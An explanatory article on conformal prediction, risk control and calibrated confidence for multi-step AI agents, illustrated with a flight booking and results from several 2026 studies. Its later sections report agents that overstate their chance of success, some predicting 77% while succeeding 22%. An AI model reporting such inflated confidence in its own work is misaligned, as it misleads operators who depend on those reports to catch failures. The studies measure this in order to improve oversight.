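# Conformal prediction and uncertainty estimates for AI agents that act in many steps

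## Prediction sets, calibrated confidence and agent runs

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment system. It works on a task by acting, reading the result and acting again. Any of its decisions may be wrong, and people who rely on it want to know how likely that is. One approach is to give each answer a probability and check that these probabilities match how often the answers are right. Another, conformal prediction, replaces the single answer with a set of candidate answers just large enough that it omits the right one no more often than a rate the user chose in advance.

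Researchers developed both approaches for single predictions. An agent makes many predictions in a row, each depending on the ones before, and acting on some of them spends money. Research on this harder case is recent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) classified 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and found almost none about agents from before 2024.

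### A flight booking, step by step

Booking a flight is a common example in this literature. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks for testing agents, has an airline section in which the agent books, changes and cancels reservations. The agent must follow the airline's rules on combining payment methods and on checked bags, some of which depend on the customer's cabin class or membership tier. It acts by calling functions. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), which used the airline tasks from the successor benchmark τ²-bench, mentions search_direct_flight, get_user_details and book_reservation. In that paper's experiments, the simulated customer opens with one to three sentences and leaves out all account details, so the agent has to ask for them.

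Suppose a customer writes that she needs to be in Seattle on Friday. The agent asks for her user ID and looks up her profile, which lists a credit card and a travel voucher. It searches for direct flights and finds four. It asks whether she prefers a morning flight, and she says yes. The agent then calls book_reservation, and the airline charges her card.

A *step* is one action of the agent together with the observation that comes back, so this booking took five steps. Write aₜ for the action at step t and oₜ for the observation. The *history* after step t is everything up to that point,

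hₜ = (h₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ),

where h₀ is the customer's request and the setting in which it arrives. A *run* is one complete attempt at the task, from the request to the final answer or action; papers usually call it a trajectory. Let Z be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. In the τ²-bench experiments success is strict: the final state of the airline's database must exactly match the state that a reference solution leaves behind. A booking on the wrong flight fails however polite the conversation was.

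Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, treat the run as a random process. In slightly simplified notation, the probability of a run of T steps is

P(h₀) × P(a₁ | h₀) × P(o₁ | h₀, a₁) × … × P(a_T | h_T₋₁) × P(o_T | h_T₋₁, a_T).

The agent's model determines only the factors for the actions, while those for the observations depend on customers, databases and tools. The agent sees the airline's database only through the calls it makes. Every factor depends on the history, so if the agent misreads "Friday" at the start, the mistake affects every later search.

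Oh and colleagues point out that an agent can act while a request is still ambiguous and commit to something that is costly or difficult to undo. An estimate of the agent's uncertainty is most useful just before a step like buying a non-refundable ticket, when the agent can still ask the user a question. It is less useful before a search, which the agent can easily repeat.

### Calibrated confidence

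The simplest such estimate is a number c between 0 and 1, read as the probability that a step or a run will succeed. An agent can state it in words when prompted, or its developers can compute it from the probabilities the model assigned to its own output. The confidence is *calibrated* if

P(Z = 1 | c = p) = p

for every value p that occurs. Of the runs given 80%, 80% succeed.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 bookings, 600 of which succeed, and a forecaster gives each one a 60% chance of success. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it gives no reason to check one booking rather than another. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), uses the constant forecast to show that calibration does not imply accuracy. Now suppose a second forecaster gives 90% to half of the bookings,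 of which 450 succeed, and 30% to the other half, of which 150 succeed. This forecast is also perfectly calibrated, but if a person takes over every booking marked 30%, the agent's own failures drop from 400 to 50.

Researchers usually measure this difference in ranking quality by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The constant forecast scores 0.5, no better than chance, the two-level forecast scores 0.81, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

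A good AUROC does not make up for bad calibration. Halving every confidence score does not change the ranking or the AUROC, but an agent told to "book if you are at least 80% sure" would then never book anything. So an evaluation has to report both AUROC and calibration, and calibration is harder to measure.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, the average absolute gap between the stated confidence and the actual success rate at that confidence. With finite data, few runs share exactly the same confidence, so people usually sort runs into bins and compare the average confidence in each bin with its success rate. The textbook gives an example in which binning hides a large error. Half of the inputs always succeed and half always fail, and the forecast stays very close to 50% but rises slightly with the input. Each input then has its own confidence value, at which the success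 rate is either 0 or 1, so the true calibration error is one half. With two bins, the measured error is close to zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that when confidences vary continuously, no procedure can certify a small unbinned error without further assumptions about the data.

They do give a certificate for the binned error. With probability 1 − δ, the true binned error is at most the measured one plus √(2 ln(1/δ)/n), where n is the number of independent cases. At n = 200 and δ = 0.1, the added term is 0.15. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* uses 200 runs per configuration (50 tasks, each with four simulated personalities), but those runs are probably not independent, since four of them share each task. If an agent test of that size measured a calibration error of 3%, this bound would still allow a true error of 18%.

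Miscalibrated confidence is easy to correct when past runs with known outcomes are available. One can replace each confidence with the success rate of its bin, fit a nondecreasing curve from stated confidence to actual success rate (isotonic regression), or fit a two-parameter logistic curve, which needs less data but is less flexible. All three methods use only the stated confidence, so two runs with the same confidence before the correction also have the same confidence after it. If the original confidence doesn't distinguish successful runs from failed ones, the corrected confidence won't either.

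### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts with an error rate α that the user will tolerate, say 10%, and returns as many candidate answers as it takes to stay within that rate.

Consider a single decision inside the booking: which of the flights on the list does the customer want? The input x is the history so far, the candidates y are the listed flights, and the model gives each candidate a probability. The method also needs *calibration data*, meaning past cases with known outcomes that nobody used to train the model. Here these are n earlier bookings, with one flight choice taken from each. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe in four steps:

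1. Choose a *nonconformity score* s(x, y), a number that is higher the worse the candidate y fits the input x according to the model. One minus the model's probability for y will do.
2. For each past case, compute the score of the answer that turned out to be right. This gives s₁, …, sₙ.
3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and take as threshold q the one at rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
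4. For a new input x, return the *prediction set* C(x) of all candidates y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

The set then contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. This probability is the *coverage*.

With 99 past cases and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.82, the set includes every flight to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.18. For the customer who asked for the morning, the model gives the 8:10 departure a probability of 0.93, so the set holds only that flight. For another customer, who has said only "Friday", the model gives the four flights probabilities of 0.46, 0.31, 0.15 and 0.08. The set then holds the first two flights, which gives the agent a good reason to ask the customer which one they want.

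The proof is short. Assume for simplicity that no two scores are equal, and let sₙ₊₁ be the score of the right answer in the new case. The set contains the right answer exactly when sₙ₊₁ ≤ q, that is, when sₙ₊₁ lies below the k-th smallest of the n past scores. This happens exactly when sₙ₊₁ ranks k-th or lower among all n+1 scores, counted from the smallest. If past and new cases could have come in any order, the new score is equally likely to hold each of the n+1 ranks. The probability of coverage is therefore

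k/(n+1) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1) ≥ 1 − α.

In the example it is 90/100, exactly the target. In general, rounding up adds less than 1/(n+1), so the sets are hardly larger than they need to be. (Ties can only raise the coverage.)

The formula includes the "+1" because the new case is ranked along with the past ones. With 20 past cases, the 90th percentile of the past scores is the 18th smallest, which gives a coverage of 18/21, or 86%. The formula picks the 19th instead. With eight past cases, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist, so the convention is to set it to infinity and return every candidate. A finite threshold requires at least 9 past cases for a 90% target and at least 999 for a 99.9% target, so an agent whose worst mistakes should be very rare already needs a lot of data.

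### What the proof needs

The only assumption about the data is *exchangeability*, which means that the joint probability of the past cases and the new one does not depend on their order. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a fixed pool are also exchangeable, even though they are not independent, so the assumption is somewhat weaker than the usual one in statistics. It fails if the airline changes its baggage rules after the calibration cases were collected. It also generally fails if the cases are successive steps of one run, which is why the example used only one decision from each past booking.

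Developers must also fix the score without looking at the calibration cases. A model trained on those 99 bookings would have partly memorised them, so their scores and the threshold would be too low. The word "split" refers to this separation of training data from calibration data. An older variant, full conformal prediction, doesn't need this separation but refits the model for every candidate answer, which is hardly feasible with a large language model.

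The proof does not require the model to be accurate, but a poor model produces larger sets. If the scores were pure noise, wrong flights would pass the threshold as often as right ones, and from a list of ten flights the set would hold nine on average. It would still contain the right flight 90% of the time, but the agent would have learned almost nothing. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method. Angelopoulos and Bates likewise stress that the score largely determines how useful the sets are but does not affect their validity.

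High coverage is not evidence of a good agent, because conformal prediction produces it for any agent. A better model has smaller prediction sets at the same coverage, and its sets grow on difficult cases.

The 90% is also an average in two senses. The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds over all cases together and not necessarily for each kind of case. It also averages over the draw of the calibration data, so a developer who calibrates once and deploys the result may get coverage above or below 90%. For continuous scores and independent cases, the actual coverage follows a Beta distribution. With 99 past cases and α = 0.1, that distribution has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 points, so coverage of 85% would not be unusual. With 1,000 past cases, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates recommend using about that many cases for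 most purposes.

### Conformal risk control

Coverage measures only hits and misses, which is often too crude. Before it books, the agent may have to list the airline rules that apply to this customer. Leaving out one rule of eight is a smaller failure than leaving out all of them, but both would count as misses for a prediction set for the complete list. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended conformal prediction to losses that come in degrees.

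Let λ be a threshold that makes the output more cautious as it rises; here, a higher λ means a longer list of rules. For past case i, let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss that the output at setting λ would have caused, in this example the share of applicable rules missing from the list. The method asks that the loss never exceed a known bound B, which is 1 here, and that it never increase as λ rises. (There are two technical conditions besides: the loss must be continuous from the right in λ, and at the most cautious setting it must not exceed α.) Then choose the smallest λ for which

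(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n+1) ≤ α.

If past and new cases are exchangeable, the expected loss in the new case is at most α.

The argument resembles the one for coverage. If the new case's loss were also known, we could define λ* as the smallest setting at which the average of all n+1 losses is at most α. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n+1, so its expected loss at λ* is at most α. In practice that loss is unknown, so the rule replaces it with the largest possible value, B. The chosen setting is then at least λ*, and because the loss never increases with λ, the new case's expected loss is still at most α.

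Coverage is the special case in which the loss is 1 if the set misses the right answer and 0 otherwise. Take 99 past cases, α = 0.1 and B = 1 again. The rule requires (number of past misses + 1)/100 ≤ 0.1, which allows at most nine misses. The smallest threshold that meets this limit is the 90th smallest score, the same as before.

In tests, the rule's average loss comes out close to its target. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to mark gut polyps in medical images, calibrating on 1,000 images and allowing 10% of the relevant pixels to be missed on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean share of missed pixels was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. For independent cases and losses that are nonnegative and vary smoothly enough, the expected loss is provably no lower than α − 2B/(n+1), so the rule is only slightly more cautious than it needs to be. However, when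 losses cannot be negative, the rule cannot meet a target below B/(n+1) and falls back on the most cautious setting. A larger worst-case loss B therefore requires more past cases to guarantee a small average loss.

Some natural measures break the condition that the loss moves in one direction. Suppose an agent acts only when its confidence exceeds a cut-off, and its operator cares about the error rate among the actions it takes. At a cut-off of 0.8, it takes ten actions and one is wrong. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 removes five correct actions and leaves the wrong one, so the error rate rises from 10% to 20% although the agent has become more selective. When the loss can rise again like this, the rule may fail completely. *Conformal Risk Control* constructs examples in which the expected loss is arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target.

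Two papers from 2026 relax the condition that the loss must move in one direction. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof uses this condition only to make the procedure stable, meaning that the chosen threshold does about as well as one computed with the new case included. Stability from another source would work equally well. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) study agents. Their threshold controls how far an agent may depart from a policy already known to be safe, and the expected loss may not move in one direction as the agent departs further. They start the search at the safe end and stop before the average loss first exceeds the allowed limit. Their method also relies on a form of stability.

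### Where the ideas come from, and why agents strain them

Conformal prediction predates these agents. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed it between 1996 and 1999, and the split version followed in 2002. *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, 2022; first published in 2005) sets out the theory at length. Angelopoulos, Bates and their co-authors later wrote the tutorial that many practitioners start from and added risk control. The theory assumes that cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. The steps of an agent's run depend on one another, and Lin and colleagues give the failure of exchangeability across such steps as the main limitation of conformal coverage for agents. The agent's actions also affect what it sees next, so an agent that begins to ask more questions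 because its prediction sets are large will produce histories unlike those used to set its threshold. A bound on an average also offers limited protection when actions can't be undone, because nine correct bookings don't reverse a wrong tenth one. In 2026 ICML, a major machine-learning conference, held a workshop on these difficulties, *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems*, which covered how rigorous guarantees could support the monitoring and stopping of systems built from several models and tools.

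## How well an agent's confidence predicts failure

Conformal prediction works with any score, but only a good one keeps the prediction sets small enough to act on. In most published tests on agents, scores predict failure only moderately well, and simple ones often do little better than chance. Better scores need token probabilities, access to the model's internal states, or past runs with known outcomes. Agents that state their confidence are usually overconfident.

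### Five sources of uncertainty

Lin and colleagues distinguish five sources of uncertainty in agents. Each calls for a different response, as the flight booking illustrates:

| Source | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | "Friday" could mean this week or next | Ask the customer |
| Missing knowledge | The agent does not know the baggage rule for this fare | Look it up, or hand over to a person |
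| Unreliable tools | The flight search returns outdated prices | Repeat the query or check a second source |
| Accumulated error | The agent misread the date, and every later search used it | Go back and replan |
| Other agents | A second agent approves the booking after reading the same wrong profile | Weigh the claims, and keep dissenting views |

An agent cannot choose the right response from a single confidence score, because the score does not identify the source of the uncertainty. When booking a flight, for example, the agent may need to repeat the search if it returned outdated prices, but ask the customer if she hasn't said which Friday she means.

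For the first two sources there is at least a way to separate them in theory. Suppose there were many plausible models instead of one, each with parameters θ and its own distribution p(y | x, θ) over the answers. Write H for entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. Then

H(average of p over θ) = average of H(p) over θ + I(y; θ | x).

The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains within each model. The second is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, which measures how much the models disagree. For example, if two models both give each of two flights a 50% probability, the total is 1 bit and all of it is ambiguity, so the agent should ask the customer. If one model is certain of the first flight and the other is certain of the second, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is disagreement, which more knowledge could remove.

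A deployed agent usually runs on a single model, which makes the second term zero by construction, so the estimate can't distinguish missing knowledge from ambiguity. Researchers approximate the term by training several variants of the model, but this multiplies the compute required and still doesn't capture the uncertainty from an unreliable tool.

### Three families of scores

Token probabilities are the source of a confidence score that takes the least computation. A language model already computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, so a developer can add up the negative log-probabilities or average the entropies without running the model again. But Oh and colleagues note that most frontier models do not consistently provide these numbers. Token probabilities also become less informative in long free text. A model can be certain that the capital of France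 is Paris and still have high token entropy, because "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are both likely wordings of its answer.

A second family of methods samples several answers and measures how much they agree. The simplest score is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. These methods need only the model's text output, but taking ten samples at each step of a 50-step run requires 500 generations instead of 50. Sampling whole runs may be impossible outside a test environment, because each repeat would carry out real actions again, such as buying a ticket.

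Agreement is also harder to define for actions than for sentences. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries may return the same result, while two identical queries may return different results if the database changes between calls. Whether two clicks on a website count as the same action depends on what the agent is trying to do. Standard tools for comparing sentence meanings don't determine whether actions are equivalent, so developers have to define equivalence for each task.

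The third option is to ask the agent to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model and adds about one line of output per step, but the stated number has no theoretical link to the probability of success. Models tend to state high, round numbers, and training them on human ratings can make this worse. The numbers also change with the wording of the prompt and can shift towards what the listener seems to prefer. Oh and colleagues add that an agent's context, which grows during a run and often contains noisy tool results, further inflates stated confidence.

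### Adding up uncertainty over a run

A score for one step still has to become a score for the run. Oh and colleagues start from the probability of a run as a product of factors for actions and observations. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging over runs turns each term into an entropy. With U for uncertainty,

U(run) = U(h₀) + Σₜ [U(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) + U(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ)].

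A run's uncertainty includes a term for the starting point h₀ and two terms for each step, one for the agent's action and one for what comes back. Oh and colleagues say a good measure should give successful runs lower uncertainty on average than failed ones.

The sum does not always meet this requirement. Suppose the customer is equally likely to want the morning or the evening flight. If the agent picks one at random, its action has 1 bit of uncertainty and it fails half the time. If it asks first, the customer's reply has 1 bit of uncertainty and the agent's choice afterwards has none, so it books the right flight. Both runs total 1 bit, but the second is safe because asking moved the uncertainty from the action to the observation. Oh and colleagues argue that a measure for agents must account for such information-gathering, and that existing ways of combining step scores don't.

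The observation terms are also hard to estimate because customers and databases don't provide token probabilities. One possible substitute is the probabilities that the agent's own model assigns to the customer's messages. Oh and colleagues tried this on τ²-bench, where a second language model plays the customer, and the scores differed markedly from those of the model that wrote the messages.

In their main test, they therefore averaged each score over only the agent's side of the run. They compared negative log-probability, token entropy and stated confidence on the benchmark's retail and telecom tasks. The numbers are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance.

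| Model and domain | Success rate | Log-probability | Entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

No score was best throughout. The scores correlated with success at the usual 5% significance level only for GPT-4.1 on telecom. Kimi-K2.5's AUROCs on telecom are based on very few failures. Uncertainty during the run was not a clearer signal, and on telecom it even fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones.

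Newer models have since replaced both of these. *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on τ²-bench and found that the AUROC of token entropy, which needs no extra model calls, ranged from 0.491 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.815 for Gemma-4-31B. Token entropy therefore works quite well for some recent models but no better than chance for others, so a developer can't assume that a score that works with one model will work with the next.

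In a preliminary test on the airline tasks with Qwen3.5-27B, the agent's output usually had a higher probability in failed runs than in successful ones (AUROC 0.205). The same model and type of score had an AUROC of 0.547 in the main τ²-bench results, so the result seems to depend heavily on the set-up. Repetition may partly explain the higher probabilities in failed runs. Ma and colleagues found that the riskiest steps of failed runs were highly repetitive, and a model that repeats itself usually gives the repeated text a high probability.

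### Carrying uncertainty forward

An average over steps treats an early doubt like any other, even if everything afterwards depended on it. Propagation methods try to carry the doubt forward. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, divide the uncertainty of each decision into two parts. Intrinsic uncertainty remains once all earlier decisions are fixed, while extrinsic uncertainty comes from the fact that those decisions could have gone differently. For the second decision y₂ of a run that starts from the request x,

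H(y₂ | x) = H(y₂ | y₁, x) + I(y₂; y₁ | x).

The last term is the mutual information between the two decisions.

Suppose the agent must first decide which Friday the customer means, and is equally likely to choose this week or next. It then books the morning flight on that date with probability 0.9 or the evening flight with probability 0.1. Once the date is fixed, the second decision has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the agent appears fairly confident when each step is measured separately. At the start of the run, however, four bookings are possible, with probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.05, and their entropy is 1.47 bits. The difference of 1 bit is the extrinsic uncertainty, which the booking inherits from the choice of date.

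UProp adds both parts over all steps. In the example, this gives 1 bit for the first step and 1.47 for the second, or 2.47 in total before a correction for the length of the run. The entropy of the whole run is only 1.47 bits, with 1 bit from the date and 0.47 from the choice of flight. UProp's total counts the doubt about the date twice, so in this example it doesn't converge to the entropy of the run, although Duan and colleagues present it as doing so. UProp is better read as a score that deliberately gives extra weight to early doubts. Its derivation also assumes that the earlier decisions fully determine what the agent observes, but they don't fully determine a customer's reply or what an unreliable search tool returns.

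Computing the extrinsic part exactly would require following every branch of every decision. UProp instead samples ten candidate decisions at each step, continues with one at random, and repeats the run ten times. It then estimates the extrinsic part from how much the candidates at earlier steps differed. For a five-step booking, this takes 500 generated decisions instead of five. Duan and colleagues compare the candidates by matching their text, so two differently worded queries with the same effect count as different.

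UProp was tested with five models on two benchmarks. In the operating-system tasks from AgentBench, an agent works on a Linux computer. In StrategyQA, it answers questions that require several facts and can look things up in Wikipedia. UProp's average AUROC was 0.771 on AgentBench and 0.628 on StrategyQA, compared with 0.748 and 0.593 for the best of seven single-step scores, averaged over the steps. This gain of two to four points requires a large amount of sampling, although the single-step scores used the same samples. Removing the extrinsic part of UProp lowered its AUROC on AgentBench by 4 to 7 points, so that part does contribute information.

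Ma and colleagues object that methods of this kind treat a run as a line, whereas a mistake at step 3 may matter only at step 9, when the agent uses its result. Their method, RUPA, represents the run as a graph. The nodes are requests, actions and tool results. An edge connects an earlier event to the current step if, for example, the step repeats it, builds on it or responds to an error message from it. The risk of step t is then

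Rₜ = Uₜ + 0.7 Gₜ + 0.3 mₜ,

where Uₜ is the uncertainty of the step itself, Gₜ is a weighted average of the risk at the connected earlier events, and mₜ is a fading average of all earlier risk. The weights in Gₜ depend on the type of connection and shrink by a fifth with each further step back. Repetition has a base strength of 0.95, while merely coming next has 0.35. For tool results, Uₜ comes from visible signs of trouble such as failed calls, empty responses and contradictory feedback. This is a crude but practical answer to the problem that tools have no token probabilities.

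Ma and colleagues tested RUPA on τ²-bench, the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, and GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. RUPA had the highest average AUROC for each of the six models, from 0.577 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.861 for Gemma-4-31B, and led the next-best method by one to five points. But with GPT-OSS-120B on τ²-bench, UProp scored 0.716 and RUPA 0.577. AUROC varied much more between models than between methods. Plain entropy averaged 0.806 on Gemma-4-31B, well above what any method achieved on GPT-OSS-120B.

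The graph itself seems to help, since replacing its real connections with random ones reduced the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.681 for MiniMax-M2.7. The scores also improved the agents' performance when Ma and colleagues had them sample several actions at each step and take the one with the lowest risk score. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen3.5-27B had a success rate of 21.3% with this method, compared with 14.1% when entropy guided the choice and 10.5% when the choice was random.

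### Learning from past runs

A developer who has enough past runs with known outcomes can train a small model to predict success. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, propose one such method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration. It computes 48 features from the token probabilities of the whole run. These cover how confidence changes from step to step, how much it fluctuates within a step, the first and last steps, and the length of the run. A logistic regression turns the features into a probability of success. Zhang and colleagues chose this simple model because labelled runs are expensive, and in their comparison on 100 to 400 runs, neural networks overfitted or gave unstable results.

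Holistic Trajectory Calibration improves calibration far more than ranking. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, it reduced the calibration error of the agents' stated confidence from 0.656 to 0.031. The AUROC, which measures ranking, rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. On SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions, the AUROC rose more, from 0.655 to 0.752.

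Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, looked for a better signal in a language model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent the text so far. Their best method takes the state at the end of each action, averages these states over the run, compresses the result to 64 numbers and fits a logistic regression. A second method describes how the states change from one step to the next. They tested both methods on three open coding models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models worked on shell commands, database queries and Python functions in runs of up to ten turns.

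In all nine combinations of model and task, one of the two methods had the highest AUROC, between 0.70 and 0.84. Holistic Trajectory Calibration reached 0.58 to 0.80 in the same tests, and recalibrated token probabilities reached 0.45 to 0.70. With DeepSeek-Coder on the Python tasks, the recalibrated token probabilities had a calibration error of only 0.002, but their AUROC was 0.52, barely better than the 0.5 of a constant forecast.

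A model's internal states are therefore a promising source of scores, and reading them during a run takes almost no extra computation. But only those who run the model can read them, so customers of a commercial model cannot use this method unless the provider builds it in. The evidence also comes from small models and short runs.

### Confidence while the run is under way

A score for a finished run comes too late to stop a wrong purchase. What an operator needs is a forecast at each step of whether the run will succeed in the end. Lin and colleagues propose a measure for such forecasts, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). After every step the agent states the probability that the whole run will succeed. The evaluator pairs each of these forecasts with the final outcome and computes the usual binned calibration error over all the pairs,

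TC-ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |success rate in bin m − average forecast in bin m|,

where nₘ is the number of forecasts in bin m and n is the total. The measure needs only final outcomes, which matters because step-by-step labels are scarce: Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found such labels in four. Forecasts from the same run share one outcome, so confidence intervals have to come from resampling whole runs and not single steps.

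Lin and colleagues compared the agents' forecasts with a simple baseline, a logistic regression whose only input is the number of steps taken so far. This baseline can do well because long runs fail more often. In ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent has to find and move objects, agents averaged 16 steps and a 97% success rate on the easiest type of task, and 46 steps and a 14% success rate on the hardest. A complicated score may therefore look impressive only because it grows with the length of the run. For a fair comparison, the baseline must not use the run's final length, which would reveal part of the outcome.

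The tests covered four models. Two answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several articles, in at most six steps each. The other two, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, worked in ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps. In ALFWorld, the counter clearly predicted failure better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.533 for Qwen and 0.768 against 0.293 for Llama. Llama's stated confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed, so trusting it would have been worse than ignoring it.

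The results were different on HotpotQA. For Qwen2.5-32B, stated confidence ranked runs slightly better than the step counter (0.591 against 0.562) but was less well calibrated, and neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only frontier model tested, stated confidence ranked runs significantly better. The runs were so short that the number of steps carried almost no information. Whether an agent's stated confidence adds anything to a step counter therefore has to be checked for each model and task.

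The forecasts all tended to be overconfident. The table shows the average forecast minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, at checkpoints early and late in the run. Positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Model and task | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
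| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four models were overconfident late in the run, though Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. Part of the reason is selection. Easy tasks finish early, so the runs still going at step 45 are mostly ones that are going badly, and the agents did not lower their forecasts nearly enough to reflect this.

Pooling all checkpoints hides how the error changes during a run. For Qwen2.5-32B, the overall TC-ECE was 0.125, a moderate error that combined early forecasts that were too low with late ones that were too high. Correcting all the forecasts with a single curve reduced the TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost as large as before. An operator who saw only the pooled number would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap separately for each stage of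 the run, including whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Even then, an operator could not calculate a whole run's probability of success from the confidence in its steps, because well-calibrated steps do not combine into a well-calibrated run.

### Agents as judges of their own work

Other studies from 2026 also found overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their probability of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded only 22% of the time predicted a success rate of 77%. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. Agents were best calibrated when the prompt told them to look for bugs in the work instead of asking whether it was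 correct.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment. Before starting, the models generally predicted that they would complete nearly everything, and they lowered their predictions as the run went on. Their judgments were more accurate after the run than before it, but their confidence in those judgments also rose, which left a calibration error between 9% and 35%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kaddour and colleagues' finding, because judgments can become more accurate overall while the confidence attached to them still ranks the runs poorly.

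In the ALFWorld runs, the agents' stated confidence gave little warning when they made an error. Lin and colleagues used the simulator's planner, which can compute the remaining distance to the goal, to identify the first step that took the agent further away from it. At that step, average stated confidence in the action was 86% for Qwen3.5-9B and 84% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama was about as confident in its other steps. Only 10% of Qwen's runs with such an error and 8% of Llama's still succeeded. The agent undid the error in about 60% of these runs, but by then it had usually used too many of its 50 steps to finish the task.

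## Why reliable steps do not add up to a reliable run

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, and at each step its prediction set contains the right answer in 95% of runs. *Run coverage* is the probability that the sets contain the right answer at every step of a run. If misses are independent, run coverage is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If we don't know how they depend on each other, it could be anything from 0% to 95%. It is 95% if all the misses fall in the same 5% of runs, and 0% if every run has exactly one miss, which is possible because 20 × 5% = 100%.

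### Multiplying confidence

Calibrated confidence at each step also doesn't determine how often the whole run succeeds. Lin and colleagues show this with an agent that takes two steps and succeeds only if both succeed. A single fair coin flip decides both outcomes. In one version, both steps succeed on heads. In the other, step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails. Either way, each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated at each step. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25%, but the run succeeds 50% of the time in the first version and never in the second.

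For two steps there is an exact formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the success rates of the steps and ρ the correlation between their outcomes, which lies between −1 and 1. Then

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each of two steps succeeds 95% of the time and the steps are independent, both succeed in 90.3% of runs. If their successes have a correlation of 0.3, the figure rises to 91.7%. For given step success rates, positive correlation makes more runs succeed because it concentrates the failures in fewer runs.

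At the same failure rate per step, positively correlated errors leave more runs without any failures than independent errors do, because the failures bunch together in fewer runs. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that correlated errors instead make success fall faster with length, because they increase the variance of the number of failed steps. The variance does increase, but only because of this bunching. If 20 steps each fail 5% of the time and always fail together, the true success rate is 95%, while the paper's formula gives an upper limit below 0.01%.

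The mistake comes from a sound intuition that errors cause further errors. If the agent misreads the date, its later searches are more likely to go wrong too. But this lowers the success rates of the later steps, and the formula compares runs in which those rates are the same.

### The step hazard

Multiplication does work if each factor is the right conditional probability. Let the *hazard* λₜ be the chance that a run with no failure so far fails at step t. The chain rule of probability then gives the probability R that a run gets through all T steps without a failure:

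R = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_T).

This holds under any dependence between the steps. If the hazard is 5% at each of 20 steps, R is 36%. What happens after the first failure doesn't affect R, because the run has already failed.

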